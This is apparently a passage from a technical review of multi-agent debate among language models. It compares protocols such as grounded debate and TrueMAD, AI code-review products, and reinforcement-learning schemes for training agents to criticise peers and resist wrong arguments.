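Agents can agree on an answer and still disagree about why it is right. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give the example of three agents that all correctly choose the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but attribute its effect to three incompatible mechanisms.

Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen2.5-72B answer about 500 questions from each of two medical tests, before and after one exchange. For agents that chose the winning answer, they split the reasoning into steps and matched each step with the closest one in another agent's reasoning. One model flagged contradictions between the matched steps, and another scored how similar they were in meaning, with 1 being identical. Wang and Yang also tested a "grounded" protocol, in which agents must support each claim with a medical fact. During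 debate, each agent must also agree with, disagree with or extend a specific claim by another agent, and must support any disagreement with a fact of its own.

| Test | Protocol | Contradictory steps, before and after (%) | Similarity, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Plain debate | 10.4 → 3.5 | 0.801 → 0.787 |
| MedQA | Grounded | 11.7 → 9.8 | 0.835 → 0.912 |
| MedThink-Bench | Plain debate | 14.4 → 5.4 | 0.801 → 0.769 |
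| MedThink-Bench | Grounded | 13.7 → 12.7 | 0.836 → 0.914 |

Accuracy hardly changed after plain debate. The agents contradicted one another less, but their reasoning was also less alike, which Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion.

The drop in contradictions is less certain than it looks, because the measure can only be computed when at least two agents give the same answer. After plain debate, 15.2% of the MedQA questions didn't meet this condition, compared with 0.4% before debate. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing questions, plain debate has more contradictions than independent voting.

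Less similar reasoning isn't necessarily worse, either. Wang and Yang count "different, non-contradictory reasoning paths" as a severe failure, but two independent routes to the same answer usually make it more credible. A comparison with reasoning written by medical experts is better evidence that something went wrong. After plain debate, agents covered 8.6 points less of the experts' key steps than agents that only voted, and the grounded protocol recovered 5.4 of those points.

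The grounded protocol didn't make the answers more accurate, and Wang and Yang don't claim that it does. Accuracy was 2.4 points lower than under plain debate with Qwen and six points lower with Llama, but neither difference was statistically significant. The benefit of the grounded protocol is that it lets readers see the contradictions. Among the 50 correct answers on each test with the least aligned reasoning, agents cited conflicting facts in 12 and 15 cases under the grounded protocol, compared with two and one under plain debate.

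Debate can also remove disagreement that would help flag wrong answers. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, the seven models judged whether pieces of code were correct. One exchange raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the exchange, at least one model had dissented from about two-thirds of the group's wrong verdicts. By the third exchange, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Split votes from before the debate are therefore more useful for deciding which answers need checking.

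A prompt against conformity would probably not have preserved most of that disagreement, because 80% of the rise in unanimity also occurred when the models reconsidered their answers without seeing any from their peers. Showing them the others' verdicts without the reasons brought the figure to 92%. Recording the opening answers, as Free-MAD's score does, preserves the information in the initial disagreement whatever causes the later agreement.

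### The case against ordering agents to disagree

An instruction to resist the majority can make agents defend wrong answers as well as right ones. Cui and colleagues' own model of conformity shows why. They write the probability that an agent gives response $r$ as

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{in}}(r)\,e^{\beta S(r)},$$

where $P_{\text{in}}$ is the probability that it would give $r$ without peer influence, $S$ measures how closely $r$ matches what the peers said, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A positive $\beta$ means that the agent conforms, and a negative one means that it avoids the majority's answer.

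Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time by itself, there are two possible answers, and all its peers give the same one. Let $S$ be 1 for the peers' answer and 0 for the other. The agent's chance of being right is then:

| $\beta$ | If the peers are right (%) | If the peers are wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (conforms) | 80 | 36 |
| 0 (ignores peers) | 60 | 60 |
| −1 (avoids the majority) | 36 | 80 |

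Lowering $\beta$ prevents both harmful and helpful flips. In this example, conforming to the peers beats ignoring them whenever the peers are right more than about 55% of the time. Hao and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice when they made agents less likely to adopt their peers' answers.

Cui and colleagues expect their prompt to avoid the trade-off by improving $P_{\text{in}}$ too, because it makes agents look for errors, but this works only if the agents can find them. The paper describes reasoning under the prompt as more rational, but its printed examples suggest otherwise. In one, Raymond was born 158,360 years before Samantha, who is now 343,769, and he had a son at the age of 248,911. The son was therefore born 253,218 years ago. By the agent's own account, one peer had subtracted 248,911 from Samantha's age and added 158,360, which gives this answer. The agent said that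 peer had miscalculated and kept its own answer of 94,858, though it also got the problem wrong with the ordinary prompt. In another example, a peer correctly decoded a cipher as "encrypted word", and the agent objected that the answer was just "encrypted". A handful of examples can't show how often this happens, but a model that can't find a real error may well invent one when told to criticize.

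Challenging a finished answer doesn't seem to help much either. Kaesberg and colleagues showed agents the result of a debate and asked them to accept it or propose something better. The agents challenged 75% of planted wrong answers and 99% of planted irrelevant ones. But when they challenged the debates' real results, their replacements were no better overall, and on the reasoning tests they made the answer worse in about 3% of cases.

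Neither Cui and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report both harmful and helpful flips, so their results can't show directly how many good corrections a contrary prompt prevents. But Smit and colleagues' experiments with agreement levels give reason for caution. One of their systems, which included a devil's advocate assigned to oppose the other side, did much better when the prompt told the agents to agree with each other 90% of the time.

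Research on people offers a possible reason why telling debaters to disagree works less well than hoped. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. They varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion, and in one version the advocate held the view they were assigned to defend. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better thinking than any of the devil's advocates. In a related 2001 experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more support for what they already believed.

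These experiments measured people's thinking, not how often a group found the right answer, and the explanation may not apply to language models. People may discount a devil's advocate because they know the person is playing a role, whereas agents in a debate usually don't see one another's instructions. But assigned and genuine dissent could still affect models differently, because an agent that reached a different answer by itself has some reasoning behind it, while an agent told to object has to find an objection whether or not there is a good one. A direct test would give the same group a minority answer from each kind of agent and count the helpful and harmful flips that follow.

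## Making each agent review a named peer's reasoning: TrueMAD

Agents may check reasoning more carefully if each is given specific reasoning to check. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to plain debate in which every agent writes advice to every other agent about the recipient's reasoning. The resulting system, TrueMAD, beat plain debate on three tests, and on average it also beat two controls that made the same number of model calls. But a four-agent debate takes 68 calls instead of 20, and the paper doesn't compare TrueMAD with a majority vote that uses as many calls.

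### One round with four agents

In plain debate, agents see one another's answers, but none of them has to tell a particular peer where it went wrong. Take the arithmetic question 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27 again, and imagine four agents with different results:

| Agent | Answer | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A | 246 | None |
| B | 15,228 | Works strictly from left to right |
| C | 236 | Calculates 15 × 21 as 305 |
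| D | 408 | Adds 3 × 27 instead of subtracting it |

A round of TrueMAD then goes like this:

1. The agents share their answers and reasoning, as in plain debate.
2. Each agent writes separate advice to each of the other three, based on its own response and the recipient's. A can tell B that multiplication comes first, C that 15 × 21 is 315, and D that it has the wrong sign.
3. Each agent receives the three pieces of advice addressed to it. A's all come from agents that got the question wrong, and B may well tell A to work from left to right.
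4. Each agent revises its answer after reading all the responses and its own advice, which it is free to ignore.

In the notation used for plain debate, the advice from agent $i$ to agent $j$ and the revision that follows are

$$c_{i\to j}^{t} \sim M_i\big(q,\; r_i^{t},\; r_j^{t}\big)$$

$$r_j^{t+1} \sim M_j\big(q,\; r_j^{t},\; \{r_i^{t}\}_{i\neq j},\; \{c_{i\to j}^{t}\}_{i\neq j}\big).$$

Every agent advises every other because the system has no way to identify in advance which agent is right. Bao and colleagues don't assign any agent to argue against another, since a fixed opponent would attack A's correct working as readily as B's mistake. Advice can support, rebut, refine or ask about a peer's reasoning. An agent that is alone in having the correct answer can then hear from a peer that its derivation is sound, whereas Free-MAD relies on such an agent to hold out without support.

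### Results on three tests

The main experiments used four copies of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B and five rounds, counting the opening answers as the first. The tests were AIME (90 problems from a high-school mathematics competition), GPQA-Diamond and 200 questions from TruthfulQA. The table gives the average accuracy of individual agents after the last round, over three runs. The three middle columns are controls, described below.

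| Test | One answer | Plain debate | Critical prompt | Undirected notes | Self-critique | TrueMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 23.06 | 29.81 | 30.37 | 31.48 | 33.33 | 35.37 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52.82 | 54.12 | 55.26 | 56.40 | 54.55 | 58.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 77.17 | 77.88 | 77.96 | 77.08 | 75.21 | 79.29 |

TrueMAD beat plain debate by 3.62 points on average. With only three runs per method, a difference has to reach about 2.8 standard errors to be significant. All three gains reach that threshold, though the gain on AIME only just does. The advice also raised accuracy by 4.72 points on average when the four agents used different problem-solving strategies. On AIME, it added 4.4 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 3.7 for Qwen3-32B.

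The gain was larger on questions where at least half the agents began with a wrong answer, at 7.13 points on average. A finer breakdown shows where it came from:

| Test | Correct opening answers | Share of questions (%) | Plain debate (%) | TrueMAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 0 or 1 | 75 | 7.6 | 14.7 |
| AIME | 2 | 7 | 93.4 | 93.4 |
| AIME | 3 or 4 | 18 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0 or 1 | 41 | 9.8 | 17.2 |
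| GPQA-Diamond | 2 | 13 | 54.7 | 62.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 3 or 4 | 46 | 93.7 | 93.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 or 1 | 20 | 6.6 | 15.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 2 | 4 | 59.0 | 58.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 3 or 4 | 76 | 97.3 | 96.9 |

(The paper doesn't print the shares, but they follow from its other figures. They come out the same for every method, even though the appendix has each method generate its own opening answers. Bao and colleagues may have sorted the questions by one common set of opening answers, in which case the groups reflect how hard the questions were and not exactly how each team began.)

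Most of TrueMAD's benefit came from questions where at most one agent started with the right answer. It roughly doubled accuracy on these, though more than 80% of the final answers were still wrong. It made little difference when a majority started with the right answer, because plain debate seldom led to a wrong final answer in those cases.

### The ratio of helpful to harmful flips

Bao and colleagues also measured whether agents became more selective about changing their answers. Their "correction preference lift" is the rate of helpful flips divided by the rate of harmful ones:

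$$R = \frac{P(\text{right now} \mid \text{wrong in the previous round})}{P(\text{wrong now} \mid \text{right in the previous round})}.$$

It rose from 0.85 under plain debate to 1.96 under TrueMAD on AIME, from 1.28 to 1.65 on GPQA-Diamond, and from 4.31 to 4.81 on TruthfulQA.

A ratio below 1 doesn't mean that debate lowered accuracy. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are right, and agents abandon 10% of the right answers and correct 8.5% of the wrong ones. The ratio is 0.85, but the group loses three right answers and gains about six. In general, if a share $a$ of the answers is right, accuracy rises when

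$$R > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The threshold is 0.43 when 30% of answers are right and 3.5 when 78% are. This explains how plain debate could gain accuracy on AIME, where its ratio was 0.85, but almost none on TruthfulQA, where its ratio was 4.31. The ratio is useful for comparing methods on the same test, but not for comparing results across tests.

The paper doesn't give the two rates separately, so the rise on AIME could reflect more corrections, fewer lost answers or both. It also lacks a control like Hao and colleagues', in which agents reconsider alone, so some of these flips probably weren't caused by the advice.

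Two other measures describe the group. "Asymmetric majority escape" applies to agents who share an answer with at least two others. It is the rate at which they drop a wrong answer minus the rate at which they drop a right one. The other measure is how often a lone correct agent is joined by another correct agent in the next round.

| Test | Measure | Plain debate | Critical prompt | TrueMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
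| AIME | Majority escape (points) | 4.6 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Majority escape (points) | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Majority escape (points) | 2.1 | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| AIME | Lone correct agent gains company (%) | 25.0 | 33.3 | 55.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Lone correct agent gains company (%) | 25.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Lone correct agent gains company (%) | 14.1 | 34.3 | 25.0 |

TrueMAD beats plain debate in every row, but the critical prompt matches TrueMAD's majority escape on AIME and is better at spreading a lone correct answer on TruthfulQA. The prompt barely raised accuracy in either case, so improving one of these measures doesn't guarantee better answers.

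### Advice or extra computation?

The three controls test simpler explanations for the gain. The critical prompt tells agents to evaluate the other answers and offer support, counterarguments or questions, but adds no separate advice. It raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on average, consistent with the small effects of other critical-debate prompts.

The other two controls make as many extra calls as TrueMAD. For the undirected notes, the model reads all four answers and writes one useful comment, and does this 12 times before each revision. Each agent then receives three of the notes at random, so it may get a note that corrects another agent's mistake. For self-critique, each agent criticises its own previous answer three times. Under both controls, agents still read one another's answers when they revise.

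TrueMAD beat the undirected notes by 2.57 points on average and self-critique by 3.19. Both leads exceed three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be noise. Results on individual tests are less conclusive. On AIME, TrueMAD's lead over self-critique was 2.0 points, or about 1.4 standard errors. On GPQA-Diamond, its lead over the undirected notes was 1.6 points, or about one standard error.

The revision prompt may also have put the controls at a disadvantage. Bao and colleagues gave it the same structure as TrueMAD's, which presents the notes under the heading "Targeted peer advice addressed to you". If they kept that heading, agents in the self-critique condition would have mistaken their own doubts for objections from three peers. That might help explain why both controls did worse than plain debate on TruthfulQA.

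Bao and colleagues call the result of this comparison "supporting rather than definitive causal evidence" because the methods started from separately generated opening answers. A stricter experiment would start every method from the same opening answers and would also send some of TrueMAD's advice to the wrong recipient.

### What the advice costs

Four agents write 12 pieces of advice before each revision. Over four revisions that makes 48, in addition to the 20 answers that plain debate also generates. With $N$ agents and $T$ rounds, the number of calls is

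$$\underbrace{NT}_{\text{answers}} + \underbrace{N(N-1)(T-1)}_{\text{advice}}.$$

The second term grows with the square of the team size, so ten agents would write 90 pieces of advice before each revision. Bao and colleagues suggest selective advice as future work, but they don't report how many tokens any of the methods used.

Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes a majority vote among 68 independent answers, or even among 20. The breakdown above gives a rough estimate for a vote among four. Bao and colleagues require a strict majority, so at least three of the four agents must be right. The opening answers met that standard on about 18% of AIME problems, 46% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 76% of TruthfulQA questions. After TrueMAD, the vote was right on 34.8%, 56.7% and 78.0%.

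The debate therefore beat a vote over four answers by a wide margin on AIME and GPQA-Diamond. On TruthfulQA it led by only two points, and that lead depends on the scoring. If a coin flip settled the questions on which two of the four answers were right, the opening vote would also reach about 78%, though the vote after TrueMAD would probably rise slightly too.

A vote with equal compute would probably be harder to beat, as it was in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Large votes may work especially well on AIME, because its answers are whole numbers and the wrong answers can be spread across many values. A correct answer can then be the most common even if it appears in only a quarter of the samples.

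### An earlier form of peer review

Having agents review one another predates TrueMAD. In *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023) had three copies of GPT-3.5 check each other's solutions step by step and rate their confidence in each review from 1 to 10. Each agent then revised its own solution once. Bao and colleagues neither cite this system nor test TrueMAD against it.

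Peer review beat both plain debate and a majority vote on all ten of Xu and colleagues' tests. It beat the vote by an average of 2.1 points, but one cycle of review among three agents takes 12 calls, while the vote apparently used three. Xu and colleagues also compared agents that saw only their peers' reviews with debating agents, which saw only their peers' solutions. The agents that saw reviews did better on eight tests, worse on one and the same on the other. This is some evidence that an agent benefits more from a comment on its own reasoning than from seeing another solution.

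The reviews were a weak point. Xu and colleagues checked 600 reviews by hand on each of two tests. Most reviews came with a stated confidence between 80% and 100%, but far fewer than 80% of those were correct. In one case, the agents had to work out how many eggs two baskets hold if the first has ten and the second twice as many. One agent misread ten as the total and answered nine. Both of its reviewers had correctly answered 30, yet both approved its reasoning, one with a confidence of 9 out of 10.

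Those reviewers faced no penalty for approving the wrong solution, and neither do the agents in TrueMAD. An agent's vote carries the same weight whether it finds a real error or invents one, and the models' training doesn't change either. Both systems therefore require reviews but lack the reward for good ones that Wynn and colleagues proposed.

A stronger reviewer seems to help more. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 2.4 points when Xu and colleagues paired it with an older version of itself, and by 7.6 points when they paired it with the stronger Claude Instant. Claude Instant's own accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

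### Products that separate drafting from reviewing

Review takes much less computation when only one agent writes an answer. In *MARS* (2025), one agent drafts an answer, and several reviewers accept or reject it without seeing one another's reviews. A "meta-reviewer" combines their comments, and the first agent revises its answer only after a rejection. With three reviewers, one cycle takes at most six calls.

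Some commercial products simplify this further by using one drafting model and one reviewer. In GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, a reviewer called Rubber Duck checks the drafting model's plans, code and tests. It runs on a model from a different company, which may not share the drafter's blind spots. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, it reports only problems that matter, states explicitly when it finds none, and leaves the drafting model to decide what to change. TrueMAD also lets the reviewer approve the work and the author decide what to change.

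GitHub (2026) tested the combination on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. On long problems that involved at least three files, it scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone. GitHub didn't publish the overall scores or the costs. It also didn't report how Sonnet does when it reviews its own work, so it's unclear how much the second company's model contributed.

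Microsoft uses a similar arrangement, called Critique, in Researcher, a tool that writes reports from many sources. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* explains that GPT writes the draft and Claude gives it a second pass. The reviewer rewrites the report, so it has more power than a TrueMAD adviser. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports results on 100 research tasks. Critique scored higher than the single-model version by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy, all statistically significant. The post's headline gain of 7.0 points is over a competitor's product, so it is weaker evidence of a reviewer's value. GPT-5.2 graded the reports, and Microsoft reported no comparison with a single model that also had a second pass.

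Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's comparison of code review setups at an equal cost of $3 per review. Two models from different companies found 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best setup using only one model found 61.3%. The reviewers worked independently, so this supports using different models but doesn't show that they benefit from discussion.

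The same tool combines findings in two ways. Its cheapest version has four reviewers and publishes a comment only if enough of them report the same problem, so a bug that only one reviewer finds can go unreported. The two more expensive versions have an extra reviewer check the findings against the rest of the code. In one example, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, but another file already handled that case, so the tool could drop the warning. In GitHub's tests, the cheapest version caught an estimated 57% of issues at a median cost of $0.19 per review. The middle version caught 61% for $1.18, and the most thorough one caught 67% for $7.90. These versions also differ in how many reviewers and models they use, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the extra check.

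## Training models to criticise and to withstand wrong arguments

Training could supply the reward for good reviews that TrueMAD lacks. Several recent projects train models for debate, and the trained models usually beat untrained ones, both alone and in groups. The projects reward right answers, useful changes in another agent's answer, or agreement with the group, but none directly rewards sound criticism. In the one project that measured the correctness of criticism, it barely improved.

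### How a reward differs from an instruction

An instruction, such as Wynn and colleagues' promise of a payoff, can steer a model's response without changing its parameters. Reinforcement learning adjusts those parameters to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely, even if the model is never told about the reward.

The projects below mostly use versions of a method called GRPO, which scores a group of responses to the same question and compares each one with the rest. If response $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its "advantage" is

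$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Suppose a model answers eight times, right answers earn +1, wrong ones earn −1, and two answers are right. Each right response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the two right responses more likely and the rest less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight are wrong, every response earns the average and the model learns nothing from that question.

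### Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning

In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Learning from Self-Debate*, a single model practises debate on its own conflicting answers:

1. The model answers a mathematics problem eight times, earning +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. The system drops problems on which all eight rewards are the same.
2. The system picks two of the eight responses. One version picks them at random. The other takes one response with the most common answer and one with the second most common, in random order.
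3. The model reads one response as its own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. A prompt tells it to find where they conflict, criticise the conflicting steps, switch if the other agent is right and otherwise defend its answer.
4. The model writes four or eight new responses, depending on its size. Each earns +1 or −1 for its final answer alone.
5. Training updates the model using both sets of responses.

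Picking the two most common answers guarantees a disagreement, but both may be wrong. Suppose four responses give 12, three give 15, and only one gives the right answer, 18. The model reads a case for 12 and a case for 15. The prompt instructs it to defend its earlier answer unless the other agent is right, but it earns the reward only if it works out 18 for itself. Training on such a problem therefore rewards solving it again rather than choosing the better argument.

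Liu and colleagues justify the method by adding a "private critique" to Choi and colleagues' counting model. An agent with total tally $A$ and belief $p$ in the right answer counts $n$ incoming answers as before. Its own critique then adds $m$ to the tally, of which $b$ goes to the right answer on average. Its expected new belief is

$$p + \frac{b - mp}{A + m + n}.$$

Suppose the agent with tallies of 2 and 3 reads five answers, and its critique adds 2 to the tally. If 1.2 of that goes to the right answer, the expected belief rises from 0.40 to 0.43. If only 0.8 does, the critique is split in the same proportion as the agent's existing belief, and the expected belief stays at 0.40. So critique helps if it favors the right answer more than the agent already did, and only an experiment can show whether training achieves this. Under the formula, the same critique also moves the belief less in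 later rounds, because the tally $A$ grows every round.

### Results alone and in debate

Liu and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. For comparison, they gave the same models ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems, without the debate stage. They tested the models on MATH-500 and three sets of competition problems (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025). Five copies of a model answered each problem and then revised their answers once, using the plain debate prompt. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the version that pairs the two most common answers.

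| Model | Debate training | One answer | Vote among 5 | After debate | Larger vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 30.8 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 32.3 | 34.1 | 35.8 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 51.1 | 52.8 | 52.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 52.4 | 54.2 | 57.7 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 52.7 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 56.3 | 56.7 | 61.6 | 65.0 |

The larger vote has 32 samples on the competition problems and four on MATH-500.

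Debate training raised the score after debate by 2.2 to 8.0 points. Part of this gain came from the models getting better on their own. The rest came from the debate itself, which raised the trained models' score by 1.7 to 4.9 points over their opening vote but barely changed the other models' score.

Extra computation during training doesn't explain the difference. A Qwen3-4B model that stopped debate training early, after using fewer resources than the comparison model, still reached 55.8% after debate, against the comparison model's 52.9%. Its opening vote was a point lower, so its lead must have come from the exchange. Prompts didn't have the same effect as training. When Liu and colleagues used a prompt that asked for verification, the exchange lowered the comparison model's score by 0.7 points and raised the debate-trained model's by 3.7.

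Three-quarters of each average comes from small tests, though. AMC has 40 problems and each AIME set has 30. On MATH-500, debating changed the trained models' scores by +0.3, −1.1 and +0.2 points, so nearly all of its benefit came from the AMC and AIME problems.

The debate also generates ten responses, twice as many as the five-response vote, and Liu and colleagues don't report a ten-response vote. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 33.3% with a vote among five responses, 37.9% after debate and 43.4% with a vote among 32. A ten-response vote would probably score between 33.3% and 43.4%, so it could do better or worse than the debate.

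Even trained agents can be misled. In one MATH-500 problem, they had to simplify (−k + 4) + (−2 + 3k), which gives 2k + 2. One agent went on to find the coefficient of k, which the task didn't ask for, and answered 2. As the debate continued, more agents did the same. Wrong MATH-500 responses in this study were also much longer than right ones, at 7,121 tokens against 2,227 before debate. Liu and colleagues suspect that long, wrong reasoning took up most of what the agents read and pulled them towards the wrong answer.

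### Holding out against wrong peers

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tested resistance more directly. Its benchmark, KAIROS, records a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and then shows the model how simulated peers answered. Some peers repeat the model's answer. Others contradict it, either with an answer the model is unlikely to choose or with the wrong answer it is most likely to choose. If the model's first answer was wrong, some peers give the right one. The model also sees a record of earlier questions, on which the peers agreed with it to varying degrees.

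The study covered five Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows their average accuracy when they could see the peers' answers.

| Method | Accuracy with peers (%) |
|---|---|
| Prompt to be confident and judge peers critically | 52.4 |
| Prompt to reflect and revise | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on model responses built from the right answers | 44.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for a right final answer | 60.7 |

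Models trained with the reward scored eight points higher than those given the better prompt, which supports training over instruction. But the same trained models scored 65.6% without peers, so the peers still lowered their score overall. Song and colleagues are inconsistent about whether training made models more stable. In their abstract, they report that the trained models lost proportionally more accuracy than the untrained ones, but in their results section they describe the losses as comparable.

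After fine-tuning, models kept about 16 percentage points fewer of their right answers and corrected about seven points more of their wrong ones. The training seems to have taught them to go along with their peers. When the peers had the right answer, for example, the smallest Llama model corrected 94.5% of its mistakes, up from 44.1%. Reinforcement learning also led to more corrections, but models kept about as many right answers as before training. When peers gave the most tempting wrong answer, Qwen2.5-14B kept 57.7% of its right answers, up from 54.0%. This improvement is modest, and the simulated peers gave only answers, without arguments.

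Song and colleagues also tried a reward for debating. The model earned it by reasoning in two contrasting "voices", such as a cautious one and a bold one, and giving the right answer. A program checked that the adjectives describing the voices differed in meaning, but nothing checked whether either voice made a good point. This reward improved neither accuracy nor resistance to wrong arguments.

### Rewarding useful links between agents

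A designer can also leave the debaters unchanged and train a separate model to control what they read. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with a small model in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*. Three different agents debate for three rounds. Before each revision, the small model selects which responses from the previous round each agent will see, starting with the agent's own. Dropping a response prunes the "link" between its author and the reader.

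The reward depends on whether the reader's answer was right before and after the decision:

| Reader's answer | Reward for keeping the link | Reward for pruning it |
|---|---|---|
| Right, stays right | $ka$ | $a$ |
| Right, becomes wrong | $-2a$ | – |
| Wrong, becomes right | $+2a$ | – |
| Wrong, stays wrong | $-a/(N-1)$ | $-a/(N-1)$ |

Here $N$ is the number of agents, and $a$ is 1 for the first revision and 1.5 for the second. The constant $k$, between −1 and 1, controls the reward for keeping an unnecessary link.

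Suppose an agent starts the first revision with a wrong answer. Its own earlier response and the first peer's leave it wrong, which costs 0.5 each time. The second peer's response puts it right, which earns 2, so the three decisions earn 1 in total. Now suppose the agent starts with the right answer, and with $k = 1$ the first two links leave it right. If the third link makes it wrong, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Pruning that link would have brought the total to 3. (The training also credits each decision with a discounted share of later rewards that depend on it.)

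Of these designs, this one comes closest to rewarding the correction of a peer, because it scores a response by its effect on the reader. But the reader may have changed its answer for another reason. Hao and colleagues' agents often changed their answers when they reconsidered alone. A link can therefore be rewarded for a correction that would have happened anyway, or penalised for an error it didn't cause.

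Ye and colleagues compared their method with plain debate and with a vote among many independent answers from the same three models. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, followed by cost relative to plain debate.

| Test | Vote | Plain debate | Pruned debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest MATH problems | 64.0 (108%) | 65.7 (100%) | 68.2 (99%) |
| GPQA-Diamond | 62.7 (57%) | 67.5 (100%) | 68.7 (98%) |
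| MMLU-Pro | 66.2 (79%) | 63.7 (100%) | 66.3 (99%) |

They conclude that the result "ends the debate on whether MAD [multi-agent debate] is valuable", but the evidence is too thin to support that conclusion. Each test had 100 questions, and on MMLU-Pro the pruned debate scored only 0.2 points higher than a vote that used less computation. When they rearranged the teams so that each round used copies of a single model, unpruned debate scored higher than pruned debate on the MATH problems (69.5% to 67.2%).

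The pruning also removed few links. The main experiments set $k$ to 1, so keeping a link earns the same reward as pruning it once the reader is right. In a later experiment with a newer model in the team, the system kept about 16 of 18 links on average and scored 65.2%. With $k$ at −1, it kept seven, which saved money but lowered the score to 60.0%.

### Learning from the group's own answer

All these rewards need questions with known answers. Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Debate, Train, Evolve*, avoid this by treating the group's answer as if it were right. Three agents debate a question until they agree or run out of rounds, and a majority vote settles any remaining disagreement. A single model then practises on the same question and earns

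$$r = 2\cdot\mathbb{1}[a = y^*] + 0.5\,f + 0.5\,e^{-L/120},$$

where $a$ is its answer, $y^*$ is the group's answer, $f$ measures whether the response has the required format and $L$ is its length in tokens. After training, the model works alone, so each new question costs one response instead of a whole debate.

The reward treats the group's answer as correct even when it is wrong. In the opening arithmetic example, where the group settled on 15,228 instead of 246, a well-formatted response of 120 tokens would earn 2.68 for giving 15,228 and 0.68 for giving 246. Li and colleagues traced 65 of the 100 failed debates they examined to agents reinforcing one another's errors, and this training would teach the model those errors. The training can still help overall if the group's answer is right more often than the model's own.

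The debates use a prompt that Srivastava and colleagues call Reflect-Critique-Refine. As they describe it, an agent looks for errors in its own reasoning, criticises two peers, and gives a new answer only if it adds at least one new step of reasoning. The prompts they print ask the agent to look for errors in every solution and explain why it is defending, correcting or replacing its answer, but don't require a new step. Reflect-Critique-Refine raised accuracy over the plain debate prompt by an average of 1.9 points on GSM8K and 3.7 on GSM-Plus, a harder version of GSM8K. More than half the total gain on GSM8K came from one of the eight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

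After training, six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters gained an average of 8.9 points on GSM-Plus. Working alone, they also beat the three-agent debates by 2.4 points. But these figures mostly come from each model's best of six training settings. Averaged over all six settings, the gain is about 4.9 points. Two of the headline scores are also higher than any score in the detailed results. One setting cut the smaller Llama's GSM8K score from 72.6% to 2.7%, and another left the larger Llama with 0.2%.

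A second round of debate and training added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues also don't compare their method with the same training on majority answers from independent samples. Those answers would give the model a similar target without any debate, so it isn't clear how much the arguments contributed.

### Paying for a bad objection

These designs reward different things:

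| Design | What earns the reward | What learns | Needs known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning | A right final answer | The debating model | Yes |
| KAIROS outcome reward | A right final answer after seeing peers | The model under pressure | Yes |
| Pruning | An effect on the reader's answer | A separate model that selects links | Yes |
| Debate, Train, Evolve | Agreement with the group's answer | A model that then works alone | No |

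A reward for the final answer can't tell a good objection from a bad one. Suppose a model in self-debate training reads 15,228 as its own earlier answer to the arithmetic question and 246 as another agent's. It writes four responses:

| Objection to 15,228 | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication comes before addition | 246 | +1 | +0.58 |
| Multiplication comes before addition | 246 | +1 | +0.58 |
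| A school problem can't have such a large answer | 246 | +1 | +0.58 |
| Multiplication comes before addition, but 15 × 21 is 305 | 236 | −1 | −1.73 |

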